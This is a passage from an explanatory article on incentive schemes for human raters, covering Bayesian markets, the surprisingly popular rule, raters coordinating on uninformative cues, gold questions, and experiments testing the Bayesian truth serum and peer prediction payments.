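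The organiser also has to subsidise the market, since all raters expect to profit. The cost depends on who is right. With a hundred raters and a price of 80 cents, the organiser loses about 14 dollars if Philadelphia is the capital and gains about 4 dollars if it is not, because then the losing buyers outnumber the winning sellers.

Betting is simpler for raters than the Bayesian truth serum because they have less to do and can work out their own payment. This could matter a great deal in practice. Lehmann, who reviewed more than 25 payment methods of this kind, thinks their complexity is the main reason there is so little good evidence that they work. However, a market has only buyers and sellers, so it allows only two answers. For a question with more answers, Baillon suggests splitting the raters into groups and asking each group about one answer, but this recovers only the share of raters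 who favour each answer.

### Which side made money?

A Bayesian market pays for honest answers but doesn't identify which answer is correct. *Follow the money, not the majority* (Baillon, Tereick and Wang, 2025) adds a rule that selects the answer of the side that profits.

Suppose the price on the Philadelphia question is 80 cents. Raters who vote yes buy the asset, and those who vote no sell it. Two thirds of raters vote yes, so the asset pays 67 cents. Each buyer loses 13 cents and each seller gains 13 cents, so the organiser concludes that Philadelphia is not the capital.

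Tereick (2021), in *Making Crowds Wiser*, gives the proof in an earlier version of the same work. A rater's expected share is always a mixture of the two shares that are possible, the one if yes is correct and the one if no is correct. Each group's expectation must therefore lie between them:

$$\underbrace{\tfrac23}_{\text{if no is correct}}<\underbrace{\tfrac57}_{\text{no voters expect}}<\underbrace{\tfrac67}_{\text{yes voters expect}}<\underbrace{\tfrac{20}{21}}_{\text{if yes is correct}}.$$

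All trades happen at prices between the two middle numbers. If no is correct, the asset pays less than all of those prices, so every seller profits. If yes is correct, it pays more than all of them, so every buyer profits.

The theorem says that in an infinitely large group of honest raters, somebody makes a profit, everyone who makes a profit gave the correct answer, and everyone who makes a loss gave the wrong one. In a finite group the same is true with a probability that comes as close to certainty as one likes if the group is large enough. The theorem assumes that:

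- There are two possible answers, and raters are more likely to get a yes signal if yes is correct. Given the correct answer, their signals are independent.
- Raters share a prior and know how common each signal would be in either case. The organiser doesn't need to know any of this.
- A single signal is enough to decide a rater's vote. This fails for the rare harmful outputs, where everyone votes "harmless" and there is nobody to trade with.
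- There are at least four raters, who care only about their average earnings and can't confer or coordinate.
- Each rater gets a separate price, drawn uniformly between zero and one.

The main change from the original market is that each rater gets a separate price. If all raters face the same price, it will fall outside the range in which people trade on the Philadelphia question six times out of seven, and the organiser will then learn nothing about who is right. With separate prices, about one rater in seven gets an offer inside the range.

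Small groups can still make no trades. If 13 raters say yes and 7 say no, this happens more than 40% of the time. Tereick therefore also proposes using all the offers that raters accepted or declined to estimate the highest price yes voters would pay and the lowest price no voters would take. The organiser can then calculate which side would have profited in a large crowd. In simulations with ideal raters, this version was right 80% of the time with groups of 20 and 95% with groups of 300.

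### Where the surprisingly popular rule gives another answer

With ideal raters and a very large crowd, profits and the surprisingly popular rule always select the same answer. They can select different answers when the crowd is small or when raters misjudge each other, because the two methods combine the two groups' expectations differently.

With *y* and *n* again standing for the yes shares that yes voters and no voters expect, and *v* for the actual share, a buyer's profit added up over all the prices at which people trade is

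$$\int_n^y (v-p)\,dp=(y-n)\left(v-\frac{y+n}{2}\right).$$

Buyers therefore profit on average if *v* is above the midpoint between the two expectations. The surprisingly popular rule instead compares *v* with an average of the two expectations, weighted by the number of people who hold each.

On the Philadelphia question, yes needs more than 79% of the votes to win by profits and more than 83% to be surprisingly popular. Suppose 24 of 30 raters, or 80%, vote yes. Yes then wins by profits, but the surprisingly popular rule selects no. Someone who knew the whole table of vote shares would put the odds at 16 to 1 in favour of no, so the surprisingly popular rule does better here.

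The difference can be larger with real predictions. If the art professionals in the study by Prelec and colleagues had bet according to their predictions, "expensive" would have needed 34% of the votes under the profit rule, compared with 23% under the surprisingly popular rule.

Both rules fail on the homeopathy question. The believers correctly predict how many raters share their answer, and everyone else underestimates it, so anyone who buys at a price between 3 and 10 cents makes a profit. Trusting the raters who profit would therefore select the wrong answer too.

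### 935 students and two urns

Tereick and his co-authors tested the method in August 2019 on US students recruited online. The students had to identify an urn rather than judge factual statements. They saw two urns of yellow and blue balls, such as a left urn with 10% yellow balls and a right urn with 40%. The computer picked one urn at random, and each student in a notional group of 100 received one ball from it and guessed which urn the ball came from.

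The researchers then asked 473 of the students to accept or decline a bet, for example that at least 41 of the 100 would guess the right urn. The other 462 predicted how many would make the same guess as they did, which is the information the surprisingly popular rule needs. Each student judged 15 of the 30 pairs of urns after a short video and five practice rounds with feedback.

In six of the pairs, one urn was mostly yellow and the other mostly blue, so the majority should always guess correctly. In the other 24, both urns had the same majority colour. If everyone guesses based on the colour of their ball, the majority always picks the same urn and is right half the time.

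About 88% of guesses in both groups matched the ball, and just over half of the bettors followed their ball in all 15 tasks. The bets were much further from the theory. Students accepted about 30% of the bets that were certain to lose if everyone else answered honestly, and declined about 10% of those that were certain to win. Even at prices where everyone should trade in theory, only about 68% did.

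To compare the rules, the researchers drew 1,000 random groups of 100 students for each pair of urns and each possible correct answer. The table shows how often each rule found the correct urn.

| Rule | 6 pairs with different majority colours | 24 pairs with the same majority colour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority, students who predicted | 95.7% | 51.0% |
| Majority, students who bet | 99.7% | 53.8% |
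| Surprisingly popular | 93.2% | 73.9% |
| Side with the higher average profit | 87.3% | 62.8% |
| Side with the higher estimated profit | 91.5% | 75.0% |

Comparing average profits worked much less well than estimating the prices first, because many students took bad bets. Estimating the prices did about as well as the surprisingly popular rule, although students only had to accept or decline an offer. But it needs more people, and with groups of 20 it was less accurate than that rule on both kinds of task.

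When the majority was reliable, following the bets lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 91.5%. By these figures, following the bets beats majority voting only if the majority is no better than chance on more than about 28% of items.

### Does it work when most raters are uninformed?

The urn experiment didn't test whether bets can show whom to trust, because it had no uninformed raters. Every student's ball was equally good evidence, and the majority went wrong only because one colour was more common in both urns. The students could also see exactly what was in each urn, whereas someone judging whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania has to guess how many people would say yes if it were and if it weren't. The experiment therefore shows that betting can correct for a biased signal when raters know the size of the bias, but not that it can find a few knowledgeable people among many uninformed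 ones.

The theory doesn't cover that case either. Baillon points out that a mixture of experts and non-experts violates the market's assumptions, because raters then fall into four groups: experts who say yes, experts who say no, non-experts who say yes, and non-experts who say no.

The earlier panel of 30 informed raters and 70 who follow a plain cue illustrates the difficulty. Suppose the asset pays the share of votes for the label that the cue indicates, which comes to a dollar if the cue is right and 70 cents if it misleads. Cue-followers expect 88 cents on average, so a price of 80 cents looks attractive. But the only raters willing to sell at that price are informed ones who know that the cue is misleading. A cue-follower who realises this will pay no more than 70 cents, because any asset they can buy is worth only that much. Informed raters won't accept less, so nobody trades. The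 surprisingly popular rule avoids this problem because raters make their predictions whether or not anyone wants to bet against them.

Real cue-followers might not reason that far ahead, given how many bad bets the students accepted. If they do pay up to 88 cents, the informed raters profit and the organiser can get the correct label. But the rule selects that label only if the informed raters expect at least 52% of raters to choose the wrong one, compared with 28% under the surprisingly popular rule.

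Bets can also fail when informed raters expect a mistake to be very common. Many people who knew that Seattle is not the capital of Washington expected over 90% of others to say that it is. They would sell a bet on yes only for more than 90 cents, and if yes voters weren't willing to pay that much, there would be no trades to learn from. Their predictions still help the surprisingly popular rule, because they raise the predicted share of yes votes further above the actual share.

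### When the event does resolve

Traders in an ordinary prediction market can profit from knowing the answer without knowing what others believe, so none of these problems arises there. Someone certain that Philadelphia isn't the capital could profit by betting against it at any price above zero. In a Bayesian market, the same person might expect only 40% of raters to say yes and so sell at 50 cents. They would lose 17 cents when 67% say yes, despite being right about the capital.

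Uninformed people also do less harm if the outcome eventually becomes known. In a design by the economist Robin Hanson, which Tereick analyses, each trader may replace the market's current probability with their own. Their payoff is the score of their forecast minus the score of the forecast they replaced. With logarithmic scores, a trader who raises the probability from 50% to 80% gains 0.47 if the event happens and loses 0.92 if it doesn't. A trader with no information does best to leave the probability unchanged, however many such traders there are.

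Baillon recommends his market for questions that prediction markets can't handle, such as whether a different decision would have turned out better or whether anyone will discover extraterrestrial life before 2200. Later designs adapt the idea to raters who have to work for their information. In one of them, *Peer betting to elicit unverifiable information* (Baillon, Peker and van der Zee, 2025), raters bet on whether the share of yes answers will be above or below what people expected beforehand. For Philadelphia the expected share would be 83%, and those betting on a lower share would win. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) takes a different approach but also assumes that every trader has an informative signal.

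## What if raters coordinate on the same uninformative cue?

The payments and bets in the last two sections give raters a reason to be honest if they expect everyone else to be honest, but can give them an equally good reason to report something else if they expect everyone else to report that. In the earlier example, teaching assistants might reward neat handwriting. If they earn more when their marks agree, and each expects the others to grade the handwriting, then each earns the most by doing the same, even if they know the subject and have read the exam. Economists call this an uninformative equilibrium because the marks carry no information about the quality of the exams.

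### Two courses with identical marks

Della Penna and Reid proved that an organiser who sees only the raters' labels can't rule out that they coordinated on an uninformative cue. In their model, every rater sees a cue unrelated to the correct label, and informed raters also see a signal that is related to it. Any rater can report the cue or pick a label at random, and informed raters can instead report their signal. The organiser uses the labels to decide which raters were informed and honest, and every rater wants to be judged so because it means more paid work.

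The proof covers every method that succeeds in the favourable case, where most raters are informed and honest and the rest guess at random. Under such a method, the favourable case is an equilibrium, but so are the cases where everybody guesses and where everybody reports the cue. The guessing equilibrium is fragile, because two raters switching to the cue is enough to make the others follow.

The organiser can't detect the last one, as a comparison of two courses shows. In the first, half of the exams are good, and every assistant judges quality correctly 90% of the time. In the second, half of the exams are neatly written, whatever their quality, and every assistant marks only the handwriting, which they judge correctly 90% of the time. The marks in the two courses follow the same statistical pattern, so any method based on the marks must either accept the assistants who mark only handwriting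 or reject the honest ones.

The original proof needs a small repair. Della Penna and Reid draw each rater's cue independently, so raters who report their cues would agree on an item no more often than by chance, and an organiser with many items could notice this. The proof works if the cue is instead a feature of the item that raters perceive alike, such as handwriting. Knowing how many exams deserve a good mark would then help the organiser only if the number of exams with the cue were noticeably different.

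Methods that treat agreement as a sign of correctness will fail when it isn't one. One could object that this is obvious, but Della Penna and Reid reply that the payment itself can cause the failure. Once the organiser rewards agreement, raters whose agreement used to reflect the correct label have a reason to start agreeing on something else. The theory does not settle which equilibrium people would actually reach. Della Penna and Reid conjecture that, with equal numbers of informed and uninformed raters, it depends on whether the cue or the informed signal is more predictable.

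### Do predictions of others help?

Della Penna and Reid prove their result for labels alone, and they mention the Bayesian truth serum as a method that also collects raters' predictions of each other's answers. But the example of the two courses still works when predictions are included. In the first course, an assistant who thinks an exam is good expects 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the others to call it good. In the second, an assistant who sees neat handwriting also expects 82% of the others to call the exam good. The organiser therefore receives the same marks and predictions from both courses.

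The Bayesian truth serum would even penalise honesty in the second course. If there are many assistants and all the others mark the handwriting, an assistant who also marks the handwriting expects an information score of +0.15, while one who marks the quality expects −0.25.

Predictions can correct for raters who follow a cue out of ignorance, but not for informed raters who follow it because they gain from it. In the earlier panel, where 70 of a hundred raters followed a misleading cue, the surprisingly popular rule could find the correct label because the 30 informed raters voted for the label they knew to be correct. In the second course, informed assistants vote with everyone else, so the organiser has no dissenting votes to work with.

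### Free signals and costly ones

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) generalize the objection in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*. They assume that a rater can work to get a useful signal or get an irrelevant one without effort. For example, a student grading an essay can see its length and grammatical mistakes at a glance, and a restaurant reviewer can describe the decor without eating there.

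They consider any payment rule that works with three or more raters and doesn't require the organiser to know how the useful signal is distributed. This includes rules that use raters' predictions, such as the robust truth serum. It excludes the method of Miller and colleagues, which requires that knowledge, and the original Bayesian truth serum, which requires infinitely many raters.

Suppose the free signal follows the same statistical pattern as the one that takes effort to obtain. The organiser can't tell which signal raters are reporting, so the payments are the same for both. Raters who all report the free signal save the effort, so each is better off than if they had all been honest. Therefore no such rule can guarantee that honest reporting is an equilibrium that leaves every rater at least as well off as any other equilibrium would.

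Some payment rules, such as correlated agreement, come with a proof that raters earn the most by reporting honestly. Gao and colleagues point out that such proofs assume each rater has only one signal per item. Assistants grading exams also see the handwriting, which is a second signal. Because it differs from exam to exam, assistants who grade the handwriting instead of the answers can still earn money, unlike those who always give the same label.

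Assistants who judge quality with 90% accuracy agree on 82% of exams. Subtracting the 50% agreement between marks for different exams leaves a score of 0.32. If they all grade by handwriting instead, and it is clear enough that they all judge it the same way, they agree on every exam and score 0.50 after the same subtraction. Grading by handwriting therefore gives them a score more than 50% higher and takes less work.

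Still, the higher pay isn't enough by itself to make anyone use the cue. As long as the others are honest, an assistant who switches to grading by handwriting agrees with them only by chance and scores zero. Assistants need a reason to expect the others to switch too, such as a conversation or a suspicion that nobody reads the exams.

### Checking some of the reports

Some organisers can check a few items themselves. In a peer-graded course, the instructor can mark some of the essays and pay students for agreeing with those marks. For the remaining essays, the instructor could use peer prediction or pay everyone the same amount. Gao and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, peer prediction requires more checks than paying everyone the same amount, even though it uses more information. Their result covers all the peer prediction rules of this general type that they knew of.

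With a flat payment for unchecked essays, each student faces a simple choice. Let *c* be the cost of grading an essay carefully, *H* the expected payment for a careful grade if the instructor checks it, and *L* the expected payment for the best effortless grade. Careful grading is worthwhile if the probability of a check is at least

$$\frac{c}{H-L}.$$

Suppose grading an essay carefully costs a student ten cents and gives the correct grade 90% of the time. For checked essays, the instructor takes the student's rate of agreement with the correct grades, subtracts the 50% expected by chance, and pays that fraction of a dollar per essay. A careful student expects 40 cents per checked essay, and a student who grades by handwriting expects nothing. To cover the ten-cent cost of careful grading, the instructor has to check 0.10/0.40 = 25% of the grades.

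Now suppose the instructor pays for unchecked essays by comparing students with one another, again for a dollar. If everyone is careful, each expects 32 cents, and if everyone marks handwriting, each expects 50 cents. For honesty to pay better than handwriting, the probability *p* of a check must satisfy

$$0.40p+0.32(1-p)-0.10>0.50(1-p),$$

which requires *p* to be above 48%. The alternative is to check so often that a single student would abandon handwriting even if nobody else did, and that takes 67%. Under the flat payment, the checks only have to make up for the effort of grading. Under peer prediction, they also have to outweigh what students earn by agreeing on handwriting.

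This comparison counts only the checks and treats the payments as free, which fits grades or points better than money. It also requires honesty to beat the handwriting equilibrium, even if students would never have coordinated on handwriting. If the instructor accepts honesty as one equilibrium among several, peer prediction may need no checks. The simple version has some practical support. Gao and colleagues report that their own system, which used checks without peer prediction, worked well over three years in a large class.

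In 2015, Luca de Alfaro and colleagues proposed combining checks with peer prediction. They arrange students in layers, check only the top layer, and use peer prediction for the layers below. If the checks make the top layer honest, the second layer has a reason to be honest too, and so on down to the bottom. Honesty is then the only equilibrium. According to Gao and colleagues, this works only if every student knows which layer they are in.

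### Paying only for what the cue leaves out

Maine is the US state closest to Africa, but most people guess Florida. Kong and Schoenebeck (2018) use this example in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, which proposes a way to pay experts without checking their answers. People who know that the answer is Maine probably also know that others will say Florida. Likewise, someone who has read an essay carefully can tell what grade a hasty reader would give it. Kong and Schoenebeck assume that, in general, anyone with the better signal also has the ones that take less effort to get.

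The organiser asks raters for their own judgment and, optionally, for the judgments they would have made with less effort. A grader might report the quality of an essay, the quality of its grammar, and its length. The organiser pays separately for each kind of information, counting only what the kinds that take less effort don't already reveal. When there are many essays, the organiser does this by comparing essays that look the same at a glance. Suppose two graders give a good grade to every essay without typos. Among those essays, their grades agree as often on two different essays as on the same one, so they earn nothing for quality.

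In their worked example, an essay's writing matches its quality 80% of the time. Graders read the length perfectly, the writing with 90% accuracy and the quality with 70% accuracy. If the organiser pays for everything a grader's signals reveal about a peer's signals, a full reading earns 0.931 and a glance at length and writing earns 0.919, about 1% less. If the organiser pays only for information about quality beyond what length and writing reveal, the full reading earns 0.0115 and the glance 0.0041. The full reading then earns nearly three times as much, but both amounts are tiny. To make a full reading worthwhile, the organiser has to multiply the payment for quality by about 424 and the payment for writing by 0.56. The large multiplier would also magnify any error in estimating these amounts from a limited number of essays.

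Graders then do best to report honestly what they have learned, whatever the others do, but whether it is worth the effort to learn it depends on the others. If nobody else reports quality, the organiser has nothing to compare a careful grade with and pays nothing for it, so there can still be an equilibrium in which nobody reads the essays. Kong and Schoenebeck therefore require payments high enough to make a full reading worthwhile for at least two graders, provided they trust each other to do it. The organiser also has to ask about the right cues, because graders who agree on an unlisted cue could report it as quality and collect the largest payment.

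Della Penna and Reid had already observed that an organiser who knows the cue can escape their impossibility result without any correct labels, by looking for raters who follow it. This has become practical when the cue is a chatbot's answer. Some raters paid for their own judgment copy a chatbot instead, and an organiser can ask the same chatbot. In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) label the items with a language model, then apply correlated agreement only among items to which the model gave the same label. Raters score well only if they agree on something that the model's label doesn't already reveal.

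Zhang and colleagues tried this on ratings of 3,459 social media comments and on 10,461 comparisons of two chatbot answers. Full protection would require that, once the organiser accounts for one answer from a model, other model answers carry no further information about each other or about the human labels. This condition failed, even for repeated answers from the same model. A weaker condition is enough to catch raters who simply copy a model's answers. After the organiser accounts for the model's answer, two people's labels must still have more in common with each other than a person's labels have with a model's, or one model's with another's. This generally held if the organiser used the same model as the raters.

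To test detection, they replaced some raters with simulated cheats. Some cheats copied GPT-4, some answered at random and some mostly gave the most common label. On the chatbot comparisons, their score ranked a genuine rater above a cheat 85% of the time, compared with at most 70% for four other methods, including Dawid-Skene and ordinary correlated agreement. On the social media comments, it beat the best alternative by only one or two percentage points. These tests favoured the method because the organiser used the same model as the cheats. The models were also far weaker than current ones, whose answers may be harder to distinguish from a careful person's.

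### Assuming an honest majority

Many incentive results leave coordination on a cue out of the model. Chen and Golab (2026) acknowledge this omission in *A Tunable Incentive Mechanism for Binary Aggregation Without Verification*. In their model, the organiser takes a majority vote, then splits a reward among the raters in the majority and a penalty among the rest. Each rater either reports their own signal or follows the default, which is the label that was more likely beforehand. Chen and Golab work out which ratios of reward to penalty make it worthwhile for raters to report their signals. With ten raters, four of whom follow the default, adjusting the ratio can restore this incentive. With eleven raters, five of whom follow the default while the others' signals are right only 55% of the time, no ratio works.

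The calculations assume that signals are right more often than not and that fewer than half of the raters follow the default. The majority is then usually correct, so a rater who wants to agree with it has good reason to report their signal honestly. Chen and Golab state that their results don't rule out the equilibrium in which everybody follows the default. With 30 informed raters and 70 who follow a misleading cue, the 70 would earn rewards and the 30 would pay fines under the same payment rule.

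*Outsourcing Adjudication to Strategic Jurors* (Caragiannis and Schwartzbach, 2022) studies similar payments for anonymous online jurors, who already settle disputes on the platform Kleros. It proves that any rule that pays jurors according to how many others voted the same way has an equilibrium in which no juror makes any effort and all vote at random. It also proves that every equilibrium has a mirror image in which the jurors make the same effort but reverse their votes. Just as many jurors agree with each other, so the payments stay the same, but the verdict is wrong as often as it was right before. The label swap in the Dawid-Skene method creates the same ambiguity, though here it arises from the jurors' incentives, and the organiser again needs outside information to resolve it. The paper's simulations assume that most jurors are well informed.

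### Twenty gold questions

A few gold questions can supply that information. Suppose an organiser hides 20 of them among the ordinary items and accepts only raters who get at least 13 right. The table gives the chance of passing if a rater's errors on different questions are independent.

| Accuracy on gold questions | Chance of passing |
| --- | --- |
| 80% | 97% |
| 70% | 77% |
| 60% | 42% |
| 50% | 13% |
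| 40% | 2% |

An informed rater who is right 80% of the time almost always passes the test, while a cue-follower who is right 40% of the time almost never does. The result doesn't depend on agreement with other raters, so cue-followers are no more likely to pass when they are in the majority.

The test is much weaker if the cue is fairly good. If the cue is right on 60% of items, 42% of the raters who follow it will pass. The organiser can strengthen the test by including more gold questions on which the cue points to the wrong label. For example, if raters might favour longer answers, the shorter answer could be correct on half of the gold questions. A rater who looks only at length would then get ten of the 20 right and fail.

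According to Della Penna and Reid, enough gold questions remove the equilibrium in which everyone reports the cue, and not every rater has to answer them. After identifying a few informed raters, the organiser can use their labels on other items to check raters who labelled the same items, and can then use those raters to check others.

### How raters respond to a pass mark

The organiser can also offer a bonus for passing. If raters must choose between working carefully at 80% accuracy and following the 40% cue, careful work raises their chance of earning the bonus by about 95 percentage points. To make careful work worthwhile, the bonus then only needs to be slightly larger than the payment raters would require for the extra effort.

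Real raters can also put in partial effort. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, analyse a rater who can vary their effort continuously and dislikes risk. The chance that a careful rater fails by bad luck falls exponentially with the number of gold questions, but adding questions improves the test less than this suggests, because a rater who is nearly certain to pass can be less careful. With a pass mark of 65% and 20 questions, dropping from 80% to 70% accuracy lowers the chance of passing from 97% to 77%. With 200 questions, a rater with 70% accuracy still passes about 95% of the time.

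As the number of questions *n* grows, the rater's effort therefore settles just above the level needed to pass, and the chance of failing shrinks only in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\log n}}.$$

Going from 100 to 400 gold questions, for example, only slightly more than halves it. The organiser can still get careful work by setting the pass mark close to the accuracy they want, but some raters who work as intended will then miss the bonus. If the organiser instead pays for each correct gold question, the results approach the ideal faster, with a shortfall proportional to 1/*n*, but Liu and colleagues note that this gives the organiser less definite control over how careful raters are.

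They also ran an experiment with 90 people on Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants. Each person saw nine pairs of chatbot responses and chose the safer response in each. Two of the nine pairs were gold questions, and getting both right earned a bonus worth half the base pay. For 45 people, the gold questions were ordinary pairs with a clear answer. For the other 45, the same two pairs included an instruction, such as to select Response 2. The table shows how accurate people were on the other seven pairs.

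| Type of gold question | Passed | Failed | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary pair with a clear answer | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Explicit instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Ordinary pairs seem to separate careful people from careless ones somewhat better, probably because people can't pick them out. But the advantage is only about four points with 45 people in each group, so it could be chance. Since everybody could earn the bonus, the experiment also doesn't show whether gold questions made anyone more careful. Even those who failed were right more than 80% of the time, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when most raters follow a misleading cue.

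### Where gold questions fall short

Some questions have no single correct answer. For example, careful people often disagree about which of two chatbot replies is better. Suppose 70% of careful people prefer reply A. A careful rater and an expert then agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, while someone who tosses a coin agrees with the expert 50% of the time. If every comparison were like this, an expert would have to check about 420 of them to tell the careful rater from the coin-tosser with an error rate of 5% each way. If 95% of careful people shared the same preference, about ten checks would be enough.

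Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, find the same problem in real preference data. In three of four data sets, most comparisons were close, and identifying inattentive raters reasonably well would take 100 to 500 checks per rater, even for an ideal expert who knew exactly how preferences divide. They point out that a company that could afford so many expert checks could have the experts do the labelling.

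They suggest showing raters some comparisons twice and checking whether the answers match. This avoids the problem of differing tastes, and in their calculations it often needs far fewer checks. But it assumes that careless raters answer at random. A rater who always picks the longer reply will pick the same one both times and appear careful, so repeating questions helps against random guessing but would reward raters who rely on the same uninformative cue.

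Even where correct answers exist, the gold questions may differ from the other items. Organisers tend to choose clear cases, because an ambiguous question can't show who is careful, and the cue may well be right on exactly those cases. If it is right on 90% of the gold questions but only 40% of the other items, practically every rater who follows it passes. Liu, Cai and colleagues ran this risk by selecting the comparisons on which a reward model, a model trained to predict human preferences, made its most confident predictions. On most of the data sets they tried, the reward model matched more than 90% of human choices in its most confident tenth. If the people whose choices it was trained on favoured long answers, its confidence could also come from length, and the gold questions would then select raters who share that bias. Liu, Cai and colleagues also suggest having experts review the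 candidate questions, which would help if the experts judge each case on its merits.

Raters may also learn to recognise gold questions, especially if the organiser reuses a small set. They can then put effort into those and follow the cue on all other items. The organiser can avoid this by checking a random sample of ordinary items after the raters have finished. The sample is also representative by design, but somebody has to judge each item in it.

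The person doing the checks must also be free of the bias. Gao and colleagues allow the instructor's marks to contain errors but assume they don't systematically favour any grade. An instructor who likes neat handwriting would reward it in every check. If no available expert can answer the questions that matter, the organiser can only use easier gold questions and assume that raters who do well on those can also be trusted on the hard ones.

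## Do human raters respond to these payments as the theory predicts?

In theory, each of these payment rules makes honesty the best choice for a rater who expects the others to be honest. In practice, a payment could stop people from misreporting what they already know, or get them to examine the item more carefully. Neither effect guarantees more correct labels, because an honest and careful rater can still be wrong. Most experiments have studied only misreporting.

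### Invented names

In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, Weaver and Prelec (2013) showed people lists of names and terms and asked which ones they recognised. A third of the items were made up, so anyone who claimed to recognise one was lying, careless or mistaken.

In the first of five experiments, 133 people on two university campuses said whether they recognised each of 72 items and predicted how many others would. In the truth serum groups, the third of participants with the highest information scores won 25 dollars. In the other groups, a random third won the same amount. Some people in each condition also earned ten cents for every item they claimed to recognise, which gave them a reason to lie.

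| Share of items "recognised" | Random prize | Random prize, plus 10 cents per item | Truth serum | Truth serum, plus 10 cents per item |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real items | 58% | 71% | 57% | 57% |
| Invented items | 20% | 42% | 14% | 14% |

The ten cents doubled the rate of false claims under the random prize but made no difference under the truth serum. People in the truth serum groups also spent almost a minute longer on the survey, 7:23 instead of 6:28, so part of the improvement may come from greater care.

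The scores penalised false claims heavily in the truth serum groups. But Weaver and Prelec also calculated scores for people who had earned ten cents per item without the truth serum. In that group, claiming to recognise an invented item would have scored +0.23 on average, and denying it +0.08. The higher score for lying doesn't contradict the theory, because its guarantee assumes that the others are honest.

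In the second experiment, 117 students took a similar survey online and saw their payment after every item. A bonus of 25 cents for each item they claimed to recognise raised false claims from 24% to 55% under flat pay, but only from 13% to 16% under the truth serum. Weaver and Prelec also compared the truth serum with a signed oath to tell the truth, using 70 participants who were again paid for each item they claimed to recognise. The oath group claimed to recognise 52% of the made-up items and the truth serum group 21%.

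Their last experiment asked 114 people to vote on donating four dollars each to a US arts agency. When the vote decided what happened to real money, 44% were in favour. When the vote was hypothetical, 76% were in favour, but the truth serum lowered this to 47%. The truth serum worked less well in an earlier experiment by Lint Barrage and Min Sok Lee. Lehmann reports that 40% of their students voted for a real donation and 81% for a hypothetical one, and that the truth serum lowered the second figure only to 66%.

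### The payment or the promise?

Weaver and Prelec did not explain the scoring formula to their participants. They told them that an MIT professor had invented it, that *Science* had published it, and that honest people score higher. Lehmann calls this the intimidation method, and argues that most tests of the Bayesian truth serum show only that people believe such statements. In Weaver and Prelec's first experiment, participants saw no scores until the end, so they would presumably have given the same answers if the scores had been random numbers.

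In *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017) had 3,854 Mechanical Turk workers flip a coin five times and earn a cent for each head they reported. About half of the workers also read that an algorithm would measure their honesty and that the top third would get 50 cents. Tails made up 43% of reported flips in the control group and 47% in the group that read about the algorithm. If half of all flips came up tails, workers reported about 14% of their tails as heads without the announcement and about 6% with it.

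In a second experiment, about 3,000 workers rolled dice and earned more for higher numbers. One group saw the current truth serum score next to each option, and another read only the announcement. Both groups were more honest than the control group but did not differ significantly from each other. Frank and colleagues concede that the threat of an algorithm that measures honesty could explain the announcement's effect.

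The theory doesn't predict that the truth serum would work here, because the serum relies on raters treating their own signal as evidence about other people's signals, and one person's coin flip is no evidence about anyone else's. Lehmann adds that participants had no reason even to flip the coin, since everyone knows how often coins come up heads.

The best evidence for the payments themselves comes from Weaver and Prelec's third experiment, in which 27 people received no explanation and no appeal to be honest. They only saw how much they had earned after each item. As the survey went on, they claimed to recognise fewer and fewer invented items, and by the last quarter they made significantly fewer false claims than the flat-pay group from the previous experiment. So people may be able to learn from the payments that honesty earns more. However, the sample was very small, and the payments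 were based on the scores of an earlier group that had mostly been honest. Even if all 27 had started to exaggerate, honesty would still have earned more. That would not be true for raters who are scored against each other.

Researchers have used the same promise in surveys on sensitive or philosophical questions, where nobody can check the answers. John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012), in *Measuring the prevalence of questionable research practices with incentives for truth telling*, surveyed more than 2,000 psychologists and found that the promise increased admissions, especially of the practices that respondents considered hardest to defend. Philipp Schoenegger found that it changed the answers to four of seven philosophical questions, but a follow-up with different questions showed no effect. Even where answers changed, they may not have become more honest.

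### If raters stop believing it

Lehmann points out that no organiser can guarantee in advance that honesty will pay best, and that raters who find this out may stop trusting the organiser's instructions.

He gives an example from a survey of experts on future energy prices. Experts who predicted that oil prices in Australia would rise by 11% to 25%, or by more than 50%, would have received a high truth serum score, but those who predicted a rise of 26% to 50% would have received a negative one. Anyone who honestly expected a 30% rise and saw these scores would have had good reason to doubt that the method rewards honesty.

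Explaining the payments in full may not help either. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2020), in *Belief Elicitation*, studied a rule that pays people for stating a probability and rewards honesty best whatever anyone else does. Participants knew the correct probability, but when they also had clear information about the incentives, more than 40% of their reports were wrong and only 15% of participants consistently told the truth. If people misjudge a rule that doesn't depend on others, they will probably find peer prediction at least as hard.

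### Trick or treat

Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014), in *Trick or Treat*, tested whether people who can see how the payments work settle on honest reporting. They recruited 1,988 workers on Mechanical Turk for 861 games with a Halloween story. In the story, a group of children visits a house that gives out M&M's and gummy bears. The house is equally likely to have 20% or 70% M&M's. Each player privately sees one sweet and tells a clown which kind it is. In most games, the clown pays the players by comparing their reports. The same players repeated this for 20 or 30 rounds. They couldn't talk to each other, but they saw a summary of the others' earlier reports.

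Under the first payment rule, a player who receives M&M's and expects the others to be honest earns 92 cents on average by saying so and 67 cents by lying. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, but so is everyone always saying "M&M's", which pays each player $1.50. The table shows what happened under each rule.

| Payment rule | Average pay if all are honest | Pay if all always give the same answer | Outcome by the end |
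| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three players, matching on M&M's pays most | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | 46% of games settled on "M&M's", about 5% on honesty |
| Three players, both matches pay the same | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% settled on "gummy bears", under 4% on honesty |
| Four players, unanimity is not an equilibrium | $0.90 | $0.80 | no game settled on honesty |
| Four players, unanimity pays very little | $0.50 | $0.15 | no game settled on honesty |
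| One player, flat pay | $0.90 | $0.90 | two thirds of players were honest throughout |

Under the second rule, players had no financial reason to prefer one sweet over the other. They tended to choose gummy bears because these made up 55% of the sweets, and some said afterwards that this was deliberate. Raters paid for agreeing could come to favour "harmless" in the same way if most items are harmless.

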